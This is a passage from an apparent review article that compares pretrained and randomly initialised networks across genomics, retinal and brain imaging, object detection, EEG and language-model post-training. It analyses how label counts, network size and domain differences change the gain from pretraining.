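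Features from Sei, a model pretrained on labels, predicted gene activity much better than the language models' features did. Sei's labels came from 21,907 laboratory experiments that measured which parts of the genome are active in which cells. Sei may have been trained on some of the test sequences, which could inflate its lead. But Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *GENEB*, found something similar when they tested the frozen features of 40 genomic models on 100 tasks. Enformer, which learned from similar experimental labels, was only moderately good overall but came first on protein binding, enhancers (stretches that boost a gene's activity) and other regulatory tasks.

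### Is DNA too unpredictable to learn from?

Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026), in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, propose that pretraining helps less in genomics because missing DNA is hard to guess from its surroundings. A reader can often fill in a hidden English word, but in most DNA almost any letter could come next, so the training signal is weak.

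They trained three groups of five BERT models, one on English Wikipedia and two on plant genomes. One plant group used byte-pair encoding to split the DNA into tokens, and the other used blocks of six letters. Every model had 90 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 5 billion tokens of training data. Within a group, the models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

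The first measurement is how far a model's predictions are from a uniform guess over the vocabulary. If P is the predicted distribution for a hidden unit, U the uniform distribution and H(P) the entropy of P, then

D(P ‖ U) = log₂ 4096 − H(P) = 12 − H(P) bits.

A model that is certain of the answer scores 12 bits, and one that gives all 4,096 candidates equal probability scores 0. The English models scored more than 10 bits, the DNA models with byte pairs about 3, and those with six-letter blocks less than 1. Since H(P) bits of entropy correspond to 2^H(P) equally likely options, the English models were typically choosing among the equivalent of fewer than four options, compared with about 500 for the DNA models with byte pairs and more than 2,000 for those with six-letter blocks.

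The five DNA models in a group were also less similar to each other than the English models were. Rochkoulets and colleagues took each unit's ten nearest neighbours in one model's embedding layer and checked how many were also nearby in a second model. The overlap was 0.54 for English and about 0.40 for DNA. They also used Fisher information to estimate how strongly the data constrain each part of the network. It was concentrated in the embedding layer of the DNA models, whereas in the English models it was concentrated in the Transformer layers, which relate units to one another. This suggests that the DNA models relied on each unit's identity and made little use of context.

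The experiment included no downstream task, so it is much stronger evidence that DNA is hard to predict than that this difficulty is why pretraining adds little. The other genomic studies can test that explanation.

Another experiment supports the premise. According to Paper Notes, *Genomic Foundationless Models* also trained two copies of HyenaDNA that differed only in their tokenizer. The copy that read single letters reached a loss of 1.180, and the copy that read six-letter blocks reached 1.215. The two losses are close, which suggests that both are natural-log losses per letter. If so, a uniform guess among the four letters would score ln 4, or about 1.386, and pretraining removed only 12% to 15% of that uncertainty.

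The explanation does poorly at predicting which models gain. In the entropy experiment, the six-letter models had the flattest predictions, so by that account they should have learned least. Yet models that read k-mers made some of the largest gains on the histone tasks, and two of the three that read single letters made the smallest. Of the two HyenaDNA copies, the one with the better pretraining loss scored 0.139 MCC on downstream tasks and the other scored 0.326, so being better at predicting DNA didn't make a model more useful.

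Entropy might still limit how much a network can learn from pretraining, with the size of the gain depending on how badly the network does without it. A network that has to learn 4,096 separate units from a small labelled dataset starts at a disadvantage, so even weak pretraining can help it. But then we can't use entropy to predict the gain without already knowing the score of the same network trained from random initialization.

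A mismatch between the pretraining task and the downstream labels explains more of the results than the entropy account does. Nearly every cell in the body contains the same DNA, but different stretches are active in different cells. As Tang and colleagues point out, a model trained only to fill in missing letters gets no information about which cell a sequence comes from. Sei and Enformer got that information from their labels, and their features did better on regulatory tasks. Both kinds of model were trained on the same kind of sequence, so the training task determined how much they learned from it. The entropy account also concerns the task of predicting hidden letters, and the two explanations are compatible, but making the DNA more predictable wouldn't teach a model about cell types.

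Blekhman (2026), in *Seven points on the current state of AI in genomics*, passes on other suggestions from the researcher Alex Lu, that genomes contain vast repetitive stretches, have no obvious equivalent of words, and have functional elements that are sparse and far apart. If those were the main obstacles, better data should help more than bigger models, and there is some evidence for this. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters, but Blekhman judges that the increase in scale has not brought the insight one might expect. In the benchmark by Ledneva and colleagues, a version of *Generator* (2025), a model pretrained mainly on genes, beat a model of the same size and type pretrained on whole genomes from many species by 0.063 MCC. That is only one pair of models, and their training may also have differed in other ways.

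Ledneva and colleagues also found that larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between size and average score. The study has no untrained controls, so some of that correlation may come from larger models having wider outputs, which also helped untrained encoders elsewhere.

*Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (Mupparapu, Krishnamurthy and Puduppully) reports that pretraining a DNA model on only the task's own sequences matches or beats training from scratch with the same amount of computing, so pretraining a model to predict DNA letters can help even when data is limited.

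### Retinal images and brain scans

Pretraining beats supervised training most consistently in medical imaging. In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) trained networks on four retinal tasks. One task uses optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces grey cross-sections of the retina, and the other three use colour photographs of the back of the eye. Most of the pretrained networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. Isztl and colleagues then fine-tuned every layer.

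| Task | Images | From random weights (%) | Pretrained (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight categories of OCT scan | 24,000 | 91.8 | 96.9 | 5.2 |
| Glaucoma | 114,381 | 81.5 | 90.7 | 9.1 |
| Diabetic macular edema | 2,264 | 87.4 | 98.1 | 10.7 |
| Severity of diabetic retinopathy | 143,669 | 48.7 | 67.1 | 18.4 |

These averages aren't a matched control. They compare eight or nine pretrained networks with four that started from random weights, and some of the large pretrained models had no counterpart trained from scratch. But the four architectures trained from scratch also appear in the pretrained group, and each did better with pretraining on every task.

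The gains from pretraining in matched comparisons vary widely around their averages. On macular edema, pretraining added 20.3 points to SwinV2-tiny, a Transformer, but only 4.2 to ConvNeXtV2-tiny, a convolutional network of about the same size. ConvNeXtV2-tiny reached 94.7% when trained from random weights, higher than one of the pretrained Transformers. On retinopathy, the largest reported gain was 24 points, for a plain vision Transformer.

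Isztl and colleagues interpret the results as showing that pretraining helps more on harder tasks, and that features learned from colour photographs transfer better to colour images of the eye than to grey OCT scans. The study can't separate these explanations because it has only four tasks, three of them in colour. The results don't fit a simple rule based on dataset size, because the largest gain came on the largest dataset.

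Each accuracy is a network's best validation score over 100 passes through the data, with one random seed and no separate test set. Picking the best pass inflates the accuracy of both arms, especially on the edema task, which has few images. This could distort a gain of one or two points, but not a gain of 18.

Specialised pretraining added little. RETFound, a 303-million-parameter model pretrained on retinal images, had the best accuracy on only one of the four tasks, retinopathy, where it scored 71.2% against 69.6% for SwinV2-tiny, which has 27.6 million parameters. On the other three tasks, a small network pretrained on ImageNet was the most accurate.

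Pretraining adds little in *Automated Multi-label Classification of Eleven Retinal Diseases* (2025), which uses about a million synthetic eye images. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A ConvNeXtV2 network scored 0.9951 from random weights and 0.9967 with ImageNet weights, while RETFound went from 0.9924 to 0.9959 with pretraining. Scores this close to 1 leave little room for improvement, but pretraining still cut the remaining gap by about a third for ConvNeXtV2 and almost half for RETFound. Synthetic images may also be easier to classify than real ones.

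For brain scans, the most informative comparison is with a small supervised model. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pretrained Neuro-JEPA on 1.55 million magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans to predict the features of hidden parts of a scan rather than their pixels. They then compared it and three earlier foundation models with a simple convolutional network designed for brain scans and trained from scratch on each task. The comparison covered 41 combinations of task and scan type from 12 public datasets.

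Neuro-JEPA beat the simple network by an average of 3.7 AUROC points, but the other three foundation models did not consistently beat the simple network. Neuro-JEPA led those three by 4.4 to 6.4 points on the same number of combinations from public datasets, so the simple network was probably ahead of them by roughly 1 to 3 points on average. One of the three, NeuroVFM, was at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues did not fully fine-tune it.

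The study doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because it has no copy of Neuro-JEPA with random weights. The 3.7-point figure also comes from the team that built the model. In the study's ablations of the pretraining method, better-designed masking, a network that sends different parts of the scan to different sub-networks, and a loss that gives less weight to the empty background together added about 6 points of AUROC. Enlarging the pretraining set added 1.3. NeuroVFM was also pretrained on more than three times as many scans as Neuro-JEPA. In brain imaging, at least, the pretraining method seems to matter more than the amount of data.

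### The fields side by side

The table lists these studies alongside two from earlier sections. The gains are measured on different scales, so they show the direction and consistency of the effect better than its relative size.

| Field | Study | Control | Size of gain | How often pretraining wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Širca and colleagues | same network from random weights, fine-tuned | 11.4 points of balanced accuracy on average | 5 of 6 models |
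| General time series | Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim | same network, random and frozen | 2.6 points of accuracy | 127 of 183 pairs |
| Muscle signals | Wu and colleagues | same network from random weights, fine-tuned | 3.3 points of accuracy | 106 of 171 pairs |
| Genomes | *Genomic Foundationless Models* | same network from random weights, fine-tuned | 0.014 to 0.177 MCC on histone tasks | 7 of 7 models on those tasks |
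| Genomes | Tang and colleagues | raw letters in place of frozen features | mostly negative | 1 of 4 models at predicting gene activity |
| Retinal images | Isztl and colleagues | networks from random weights, partly matched | 5.2 to 18.4 points of accuracy | 16 of 16 matched pairs |
| Brain scans | Huang and colleagues | small supervised network | 3.7 points of AUROC for the best model | 1 of 4 models on average |

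Pretrained weights beat random ones on average in all the matched fine-tuning comparisons, but they won every time only in the retinal study. Language is the other field where the benefit is reliable, at least on ordinary text, as the BERT experiments showed. ImageNet weights usually come from training on labels, as do the features of Sei and Enformer. Labels may partly explain the retinal result, but they can't be the whole reason, because a network pretrained on photographs without labels was among the top five on three of the four retinal tasks.

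Small supervised models are hard to beat in most of these fields. The network that takes raw letters as input in genomics and the simple convolutional network for brain scans are strong baselines, as EEGNet is in EEG and ROCKET is in time series. The recurrent network in EMG fell short, but it was also the least carefully prepared baseline.

Networks that learn well from labels alone usually gain little from pretraining. This is true of MOMENT-S in EMG, Caduceus in genomics and ConvNeXtV2-tiny on macular edema, as it was of CBraMod in EEG. But networks that learn poorly from labels alone don't always gain much either. BRANT and PatchTST did badly on EMG from random weights, and pretraining hardly helped.

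Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because bad luck or poor tuning in the randomly initialized networks lowers their score and raises the gain from pretraining by the same amount. Training those networks with several seeds and separately tuned settings would show how much of the pattern is real. Of the fine-tuning studies here, only the genomic one tuned its randomly initialized networks this thoroughly, and its gains were modest.

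## How does the amount of data change the answer?

The usual expectation is that pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. A pretrained network already has useful features and should need only a few examples to apply them, while a network that starts from random weights must also learn the features. With enough labels, the second network should catch up. Results from other fields don't fit this expectation neatly, since the largest gain on retinal images came on the largest dataset. But those results came from different tasks, and a cleaner test trains the same networks on increasingly large portions of one dataset.

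### Object detection with and without ImageNet

For years, developers routinely started object detectors from weights pretrained on ImageNet. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained a standard detector without the pretrained weights on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with objects marked by people. They scored it by average precision (AP), which measures how well a detector finds objects and places boxes around them, on a scale from 0 to 100. ImageNet pretraining used category labels, unlike the self-supervised pretraining of EEG models.

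With all 118,000 training images and a common schedule of 180,000 training steps, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 and the randomly initialised one 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. Pretraining saved training time but did not raise the final accuracy, which a comparison that stopped early would have missed. The longer schedule did not give the randomly initialised detector an unfair advantage, because ImageNet pretraining uses about 128 million images, counting repeats, while the longest COCO run uses about 8.5 million larger ones.

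They then cut the number of COCO images:

| COCO training images | Pretrained on ImageNet (AP) | From random weights (AP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 0.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0.0 |
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 | −0.2 |

For the reduced sets, He and colleagues tuned the settings on the pretrained detector and reused them for the randomly initialized one. This favours pretraining, so the ties at 10,000 and 35,000 images are more convincing, but pretraining's gains with fewer images are less so. When they tuned the randomly initialized detector on 1,000 images, its score rose from 3.5 to 5.4. It still scored well below the pretrained detector despite fitting the training images as closely, so the problem was overfitting.

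*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2019) concluded that ImageNet pretraining was largely a workaround for a shortage of labelled data or computing. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2020) supported this. ImageNet pretraining improved its detectors when they were trained on a fifth of the COCO labels, but made them worse when they were trained on all of them. The ImageNet images still helped through self-training, in which a model trained on the labelled COCO images labels the ImageNet images, and a new model learns from both. This added 1.3 to 3.4 AP at every dataset size, including the full one.

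Pretraining methods have also improved. Li, Xie and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2018 paper's comparison on all of COCO with Transformers in *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers*. They tuned the settings separately for each kind of starting weights on the smaller of two networks, and trained for up to 400 passes through the data from random weights, against 100 from pretrained ones. Pretraining on ImageNet's labels again did worse than random weights, by 1.0 AP on the smaller network and 1.4 on the larger. Pretraining by masked reconstruction beat random weights by 1.4 and 2.6 AP respectively. A large labelled dataset can therefore make one kind of pretraining useless while another kind still helps.

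### Counting the labels saved

A gain in accuracy doesn't tell a hospital or a laboratory how much labelling it could avoid. Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, measure pretraining in labels instead. Suppose a pretrained network reaches some accuracy with n labels, and the same network needs n̂ labels to reach it from random weights. The utility of pretraining is then

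U(n) = n̂ / n − 1

If the pretrained network needs 100 labels and the randomly initialized one needs 500 to perform equally well, the utility is 4, because training from scratch takes 400 extra labels, four times the pretrained network's 100. A utility of zero means that pretraining saves no labels. The utility can't be calculated where the pretrained network does better than the randomly initialized one ever did, because n̂ is unknown.

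Newell and Deng rendered images of objects such as chairs and airplanes so that they could get as many labels as they wanted and control the texture, colour, viewpoint and lighting. Each dataset had 240,000 or 480,000 images, some of which they set aside for testing. They pretrained on all the training images in a dataset with four self-supervised methods, then fine-tuned on increasing numbers of labels.

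Pretraining most often stopped helping before accuracy levelled off, although it could instead have raised the final accuracy or reached the same final accuracy with fewer labels. Its benefit was large with few labels and fell towards zero as labels were added, while the pretrained network and the one trained from scratch were both still improving. The researchers take this as a sign that pretraining mainly reduces overfitting, because if it helped the network fit the training data better, it should also have helped with many labels.

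Their setting favoured pretraining in one respect, because the unlabelled images came from exactly the same source as the labelled ones. Cutting the unlabelled images to an eighth of their number had no effect or modestly hurt performance, which suggests that simple rendered objects don't require much pretraining data.

### EEG-Arena

Results from the largest test of these questions in EEG suggest the opposite. Chen and colleagues, whose ten from-scratch controls were discussed earlier, released the benchmark, EEG-Arena, in September 2026. It has more than 20,000 evaluations, covering 30 pretrained models (versions of 20 designs) and 25 supervised baselines on 57 tasks from 23 datasets. The tasks include motor imagery, sleep, clinical diagnosis, emotion and identifying which speaker a person is listening to.

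The baselines are also stronger than usual. They include networks built for sleep staging, epilepsy and emotion recognition, whereas EEGNet was the only baseline in *Beyond Accuracy*. Pretrained models still ranked above the supervised ones on most tasks. Their lead was clearest in recordings that use one shared reference and smaller in bipolar recordings, where each channel is the difference between two electrodes. REVE's smaller version ranked first among the pretrained models on the non-bipolar tasks. Chen and colleagues excluded any result where a model's pretraining data directly overlapped with the test dataset. Several of these researchers also built HEAR, one of the high-ranking models. Average ranks don't show how large the leads were.

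The experiment on labels compared ten pretrained models with their from-scratch controls, training each on 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training data. The score was balanced accuracy for two-class tasks and average F1 across classes for the others. The pretrained models led their controls by an average of 0.4 points at 2% of the data and 8.2 points at 100%. At 25% and above, all ten pretrained models beat their controls.

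This is the opposite of what people usually expect. Their explanation is that pretraining gives a network general features, but the network needs enough labels to connect them to a task. They also write that pretrained models can do better even when labels are limited, but an average gain of 0.4 points is weak evidence for this.

In a separate experiment, REVE's smaller version was pretrained six times, on 600, 1,500, 3,000, 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 hours of EEG, with the same architecture, objective and optimiser. After full fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 30,000 hours scored 6.69 points higher than the one pretrained on 600 hours when the test people also appeared in training, and 4.22 points higher when they didn't. Going from 600 to 30,000 hours doubles the data about 5.6 times, so on average each doubling added roughly 1.2 points within subjects and 0.75 across subjects. These figures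 compare two pretrained models, so they don't include any gain from the first 600 hours.

Chen and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights, relative to their original size, and how much it changed the features the network computes. With more pretraining data, the weights moved less but the final features changed more. From 15,000 hours upwards, the changes in features also reached the middle layers. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that better pretrained networks need smaller weight changes to adapt. We can't tell from this experiment whether this difference in adaptation caused the higher scores, because the amount of data changed both.

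Larger networks were not reliably better. The 69-million-parameter version of REVE beat the 408-million-parameter version on both bipolar and non-bipolar tasks. The developers may also have trained the two versions differently, so this comparison is weaker evidence on size than the experiment on hours is on data.

### Why the gain can rise and then fall

The finding that the gain grows with labels and the expectation that it shrinks can both be true of the same pair of networks. Take an invented two-class task in which accuracy depends on the number of labels n as follows:

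accuracy = 0.5 + 0.4 × n / (n + k)

Accuracy starts at 50%, which is chance, and approaches 90% as the number of labels grows. The constant k is the number of labels at which accuracy reaches 70%, halfway between the two. Suppose k is 250 for the pretrained network and 1,000 for the same network trained from random weights.

| Labels (invented task) | Pretrained (%) | From random weights (%) | Gain (points) | Ratio of accuracy above chance |
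|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53.0 | 50.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 61.4 | 53.6 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 76.7 | 63.3 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 85.6 | 76.7 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 89.0 | 86.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

(The gains come from unrounded accuracies.) With 20 labels, neither network has learned much, so there is little room for a difference. With 10,000, both are close to the ceiling. Subtracting one curve from the other gives

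gain = 0.4 × (1,000 − 250) / (n + 1,250 + 250,000 / n)

The gain is largest when the denominator is smallest, which happens when n = 250,000 / n. The peak is therefore at n = √(250 × 1,000) = 500 labels.

On this task, a network without pretraining always needs 4n labels to match the pretrained network with n, so Newell and Deng's utility is 3 at every point. Yet a researcher who tested 20 to 500 labels would report that pretraining helps more as labels increase, while one who tested 500 to 10,000 would report that it helps less. On real tasks utility can vary, and in Newell and Deng's experiments it fell as labels increased.

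Both sides of the peak appear in real data. *Towards foundation-style models for energy-frontier heterogeneous neutrino detectors via self-supervised pre-training* (2026) tests networks that analyse particle detector events, using 100 to 100,000 labelled events. With 100 to 300 events, pretraining gave no consistent advantage in estimating continuous quantities. With 1,000, it cut the average error in locating an interaction from 239 mm to 100 mm. At identifying the type of neutrino, the pretrained network with 1,000 events (AUROC 0.818) beat the randomly initialised one with 10,000 (0.807), so pretraining reduced the number of labelled events needed by more than a factor of ten.

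*Phenomenon-Graph JEPA* (2026), a method for monitoring breathing and heartbeat without touching the body, gained less from pretraining as labels increased. It beat matched supervised training by 7.6 points of F1 with about 1% of the labels and by 1.4 with all of them. In a second setup, which applied extra transformations to the data during downstream training, the supervised network did better with 50% or more of the labels. The test had only ten people, but in the first setup the pretrained network did better for all ten when scores were combined across label budgets. In medical image segmentation, *nnFoundation* (2026) also reports its largest gains with few labels, including an average of 3 points on a 100-point overlap score with ten training cases.

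If EEG tasks behave like the invented one, the gain from pretraining on most EEG-Arena tasks is still below its peak and rising when all the labels are used. That is plausible, since EEG is noisy and people differ a lot. But the fine-tuning method could also make the gain rise with more labels. In the REVE experiments by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues, the gain under ordinary full fine-tuning was larger with all the labels than with 32 per class. With a frozen encoder, it was smaller with all the labels. Training the head first restored the gain at 32 per class. Some of the rise in EEG-Arena may therefore come from fine-tuning that damages the pretrained weights when there are few labels. Repeating the 2% and 5% runs with the head trained first would show how much.

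### When a ratio and a difference disagree

The last column of the invented table, which divides the pretrained network's accuracy above chance by the other network's, falls steadily while the gain rises and then falls. The COCO results are similar at the low end. The gain was about the same with 1,000 images as with 3,500, but the pretrained detector's score was 2.8 times the random one's with 1,000 images and 1.7 times with 3,500.

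Kommineni, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-dimensional Framework for Evaluating Generalization in EEG Foundation Models*, use this kind of ratio, which they call sample efficiency:

sample efficiency = (foundation model's score − chance) / (supervised model's score − chance)

One study compared CSBrain, a foundation model with 9 million parameters, with a version of EEGNet that has about 20,000. On sleep staging with a linear probe, the ratio fell from 2.91 with 240 labelled segments (about two hours of sleep) to 1.63 with 480, 1.37 with 960 and 1.12 with 1,920. LoRA gave somewhat higher ratios with the same downward trend.

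This doesn't necessarily contradict EEG-Arena, because the ratio can fall while the difference in points rises. The comparison is also with a small model of another architecture, so it measures the lead over that model and not the gain from pretraining.

On four-class motor imagery with 50 to 200 trials, the average ratio was always below 1, which favours EEGNet, but the ratios varied widely. With 50 trials, the linear probe's ratio averaged 0.76 with a standard deviation of 1.45. When both models are close to chance, the formula divides one small, noisy number by another, so these ratios are a poor measure of the size of EEGNet's lead. The difference in points would be more stable.

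### Shares of a dataset and numbers of labels

EEG-Arena sets its data budgets as percentages, so the same budget can mean very different amounts of data. Using the dataset sizes given earlier, 2% of the training trials in BCI IV 2b is 128 trials, while 2% of TUAB's segments is about 8,000. EEG-Arena cuts its recordings differently, so its counts will differ, but not by enough to close this gap.

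On the invented task, going from 2% to 100% of the labels would raise the gain from pretraining from 2.2 points to 12 on a dataset with 1,000 labels, but lower it from 8.9 to 0.3 on one with 100,000. An average over tasks of many sizes, like the one in EEG-Arena, can therefore hide a fall on the large datasets behind a rise on the small ones. Plotting each task's gain against its number of labels would show both trends.

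*DARWIN* (2026), a model for marine data, is an extreme case of a large training set. Even its smallest share, 0.1%, is 871 labelled samples, which is more than many EEG laboratories collect. At every share, the pretrained network estimated chlorophyll in the sea better than the same network trained from random weights. With 10% of the data, its average error was 0.066 mg per cubic metre, lower than the 0.070 that the other reached with all the data.

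The label budget should include the labels used to choose a model. EEG-Arena keeps its validation set at full size for every budget, so at 2% a network could have more labelled examples for validation than for training. A laboratory with only 2% of the labels would not have that validation set. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues include validation in the budget, so 32 labels per class means 24 for training and 8 for validation. They also drew the labelled examples five times, since with so few the result depends on which ones are drawn. With their encoders frozen, the gains at 32 and 128 labels per class were still concentrated in sleep and clinical tasks.

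Cutting the labels often cuts the amount of training as well. If the number of passes through the data stays fixed, 2% of the labels means 2% of the weight updates. Too few updates usually favour the pretrained network, as the shorter COCO schedule did. For that reason, *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026), a study of very small networks, only describes its comparisons with training from scratch and does not test them. But with extremely few updates, both networks may stay near chance, and the gain would then be small for a reason that has little to do with labels. He and colleagues let each network train for as long as it needed. With 10,000 images, the pretrained detector peaked after 60,000 steps, while the randomly initialized one took 220,000 to reach nearly the same score.

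### Cutting down one dataset and comparing several

Many claims about data size come from comparing different datasets. EEG-FM-Audit, for example, compares a nine-person dataset with two large hospital collections. Such comparisons also change the task, equipment and number of classes, any of which could affect the gain from pretraining.

The detection experiments show that the number of images is a poor measure of how much a network can learn from them. He and colleagues trained detectors on about 15,000 images from PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset. That is more than the 10,000 COCO images on which pretraining made no difference. On VOC, the pretrained detector scored 82.7 and the randomly initialized one 77.6, and longer training did not close the gap. The researchers suspect that the VOC images contain less to learn from. Each has an average of 2.3 marked objects, compared with about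 7 in COCO, and VOC covers 20 categories instead of 80.

In the invented model, a harder task would have larger values of k. Suppose a second task has k = 10,000 with pretraining and 40,000 without, so the gain from pretraining peaks at 20,000 labels. Increasing the number of labels from 5,000 to 50,000 lowers the gain on the first task from 4.8 to 0.6 points and raises it on the second from 8.9 to 11.1. Two EEG datasets of equal size, say one for sleep staging and one for emotion recognition, could differ in the same way.

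Subsampling a single dataset avoids most of these problems, but researchers still have to choose what to remove. A smaller EEG dataset could have fewer people or fewer examples from each person. Kommineni and colleagues compared drawing a given total number of labelled segments from one, two or four people, and found that the total mattered much more than the number of people. One to four people is a narrow range, though, and they note that earlier work with much larger training sets found some benefit from adding people.

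### Larger networks have more to gain

The benefit of pretraining at a given number of labels depends on the size of the network. In Newell and Deng's experiments, the utility of pretraining was always higher for ResNet50, a large convolutional network, than for the much smaller ResNet9. With few labels, ResNet50 did worse than ResNet9 when both started from random weights, but better when both were pretrained. In Li and colleagues' detectors, the gain from masked pretraining was almost twice as large with the larger Transformer.

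In the invented task, a larger network might overfit more, raising the randomly initialized network's k from 1,000 to 4,000 while the pretrained network's k stays at 250. The peak gain would then rise from 13 to 24 points and move from 500 to 1,000 labels. Part of the larger gain would come from the weaker control.

At the other extreme, in very small networks, pretraining may do nothing. *Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows* (Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) compared ImageNet weights with random weights as starting points for two families of convolutional networks. Their backbones, the layers that extract features, ranged from about 17,000 to 3.6 million parameters. One test trained detectors on colour images and evaluated them on infrared images of the same kind of scene. Above about 100,000 parameters, the gain from pretraining tended to grow with size. Below that, it scattered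 around zero, mostly within the variation between runs. Adding pretraining on COCO gave a more reliable gain in the larger networks, but that gain also shrank as the networks got smaller. The pattern held across different amounts of fine-tuning data.

A very small network may not be able to store general features that its task doesn't require. The versions of EEGNet in EEG-FM-Audit have at most 9,400 parameters. If a similar size threshold exists for EEG, pretraining them would help little, and a hospital that wants a tiny model would do better to work on labels and tuning. The threshold comes from photographs and from tests on a different kind of image, so the exact number probably won't carry over to EEG.

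EEG-Arena's finding that larger models don't score higher is consistent with these results. It concerns final scores, while the other studies measure how much a network improves on a randomly initialized version of itself.

### When labels are plentiful

Language models let researchers test pretraining with an enormous amount of supervised data. Developers pretrain a model on general text and then post-train it, usually starting with supervised training on example questions and answers. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) asked how much pretraining still matters when post-training uses this much data.

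The experiment compared three versions of Qwen-2.5 at each of four sizes. One had been pretrained by its developers on 18 trillion tokens (pieces of words), one started from random weights, and one was pretrained on only 10 billion tokens of general text, less than 0.1% of the full amount. Each version then went through about 100 billion tokens of supervised training on either mathematics or programming problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the average percentage across four mathematics competitions.

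| Parameters | Maths: no pretraining | Maths: under 0.1% | Maths: full | Code: no pretraining | Code: under 0.1% | Code: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.7 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 29.7 | 49.2 |
| 3 billion | 24.9 | 30.1 | 45.9 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 55.6 |
| 7 billion | 27.1 | 39.2 | 47.9 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 58.7 |
| 14 billion | 29.0 | 42.2 | 44.8 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 60.3 |

The models without pretraining did well. The 14-billion-parameter one solved 51.0% of the programming problems, while the pretrained model of that size solved 5.8% before any supervised training. But even with 100 billion tokens of task data, full pretraining still added between 9 and 21 points. The models without pretraining improved fastest in the first 20,000 of 50,000 steps, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap further.

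The short pretraining closed 84% of the gap in mathematics for the largest model and 25% for the 3-billion-parameter model. It made the smallest model worse in both mathematics and code, and had no effect on the 3-billion-parameter model's code results. This fits the pattern that larger networks gain more, though the evidence here comes from very little pretraining and one run of each model. Hassid and colleagues suggest that most of the gap reflects a better starting point and basic language skills rather than specialised knowledge. That is a reasonable guess for the larger models, but it doesn't explain why the smallest one lost ground. Although the short stage is labelled 0.1%, it used ten billion tokens, twice what each BERT model in the DNA entropy experiment had for its entire pretraining.

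Calling this training "supervised" also needs some qualification. Other language models wrote the worked solutions in these datasets, so the models without pretraining learned indirectly from pretrained ones. They learned by predicting each solution token by token, as in pretraining, so they could pick up language from these long labels. An EEG model can't do that from a label such as "abnormal".

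Hassid and colleagues chose competition mathematics and programming because the field concentrates on them and large open datasets exist for both. They acknowledge that these subjects need little knowledge of the world, which favours models without pretraining. The skills were also narrow, since models trained only on mathematics did badly on code and vice versa, with or without pretraining. Their experiment stopped before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. That stage needs a model that already solves some of the problems, and they still regard pretraining as critical for producing one.

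## Does pretraining help more when people, sites and devices differ?

Ten thousand EEG segments might come from nine people in one laboratory or from a thousand patients in twenty hospitals, and both would count as the same label budget. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues point out that their budget counts labelled windows, not the people whose recordings were annotated. Variety across people, sites and devices may matter as much as the number of segments.

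### What can differ between recordings

Models usually do worse on people they haven't trained on, but frozen encoders did poorly on four-class motor imagery even with training data from the test person. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* trained classifiers on the outputs of five EEG foundation models. Average accuracy was 31.7% when the classifiers trained with data from the test person and 30.5% when they trained only on other people's data, where chance is 25%. Testing on unfamiliar people can make a much bigger difference after full fine-tuning, as the knee-injury task in the muscle-signal benchmark showed.

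Hospitals differ in their patients, how technicians record them and how doctors assign labels. Devices differ in their amplifiers and filters, and the mains supply adds interference at 50 Hz in some countries and 60 Hz in others.

Sensor layouts are a particular problem in EEG. In *OmniEEG-Bench*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten foundation models on 58 tasks from 54 datasets, whose recordings have 1 to 129 channels. BrainOmni uses the position of each electrode on the head, LaBraM looks up the electrode's name in a fixed list, and EEGMamba fills missing channels with zeros. When Lu and colleagues blanked out 60% or more of the channels, most models fell close to chance. In EEG-Arena, Chen and colleagues found that, on most of the layouts they tried, models that accept any layout scored higher than models tied to one. These are final scores, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean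 that the more flexible models gained more from pretraining.

Datasets may also differ in which diagnoses they include or in how common each one is. A model that has learned how common each diagnosis is at one hospital will make systematic mistakes at another.

### Two opposite expectations

One argument is that pretraining helps more when people, sites and devices differ. Suppose a hospital labels scans from a single scanner. A network that starts from random weights can lower its loss with any feature that correlates with the diagnosis in those scans, including a quirk of the scanner. A network pretrained to reconstruct scans from dozens of scanners starts with features that describe anatomy on all of them, so fine-tuning is more likely to build on those features. On this view, pretraining should help more as the test patients become less like the labelled examples.

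Pretraining could instead help less when people, sites and devices differ. An encoder learns to keep the information that helps it reconstruct its pretraining data and to discard the rest. If a new hospital's recordings look different, the encoder may discard information the new task needs, while random filters have no systematic bias against that information. The gain from pretraining should then shrink as the task becomes less like the pretraining data, and could become negative.

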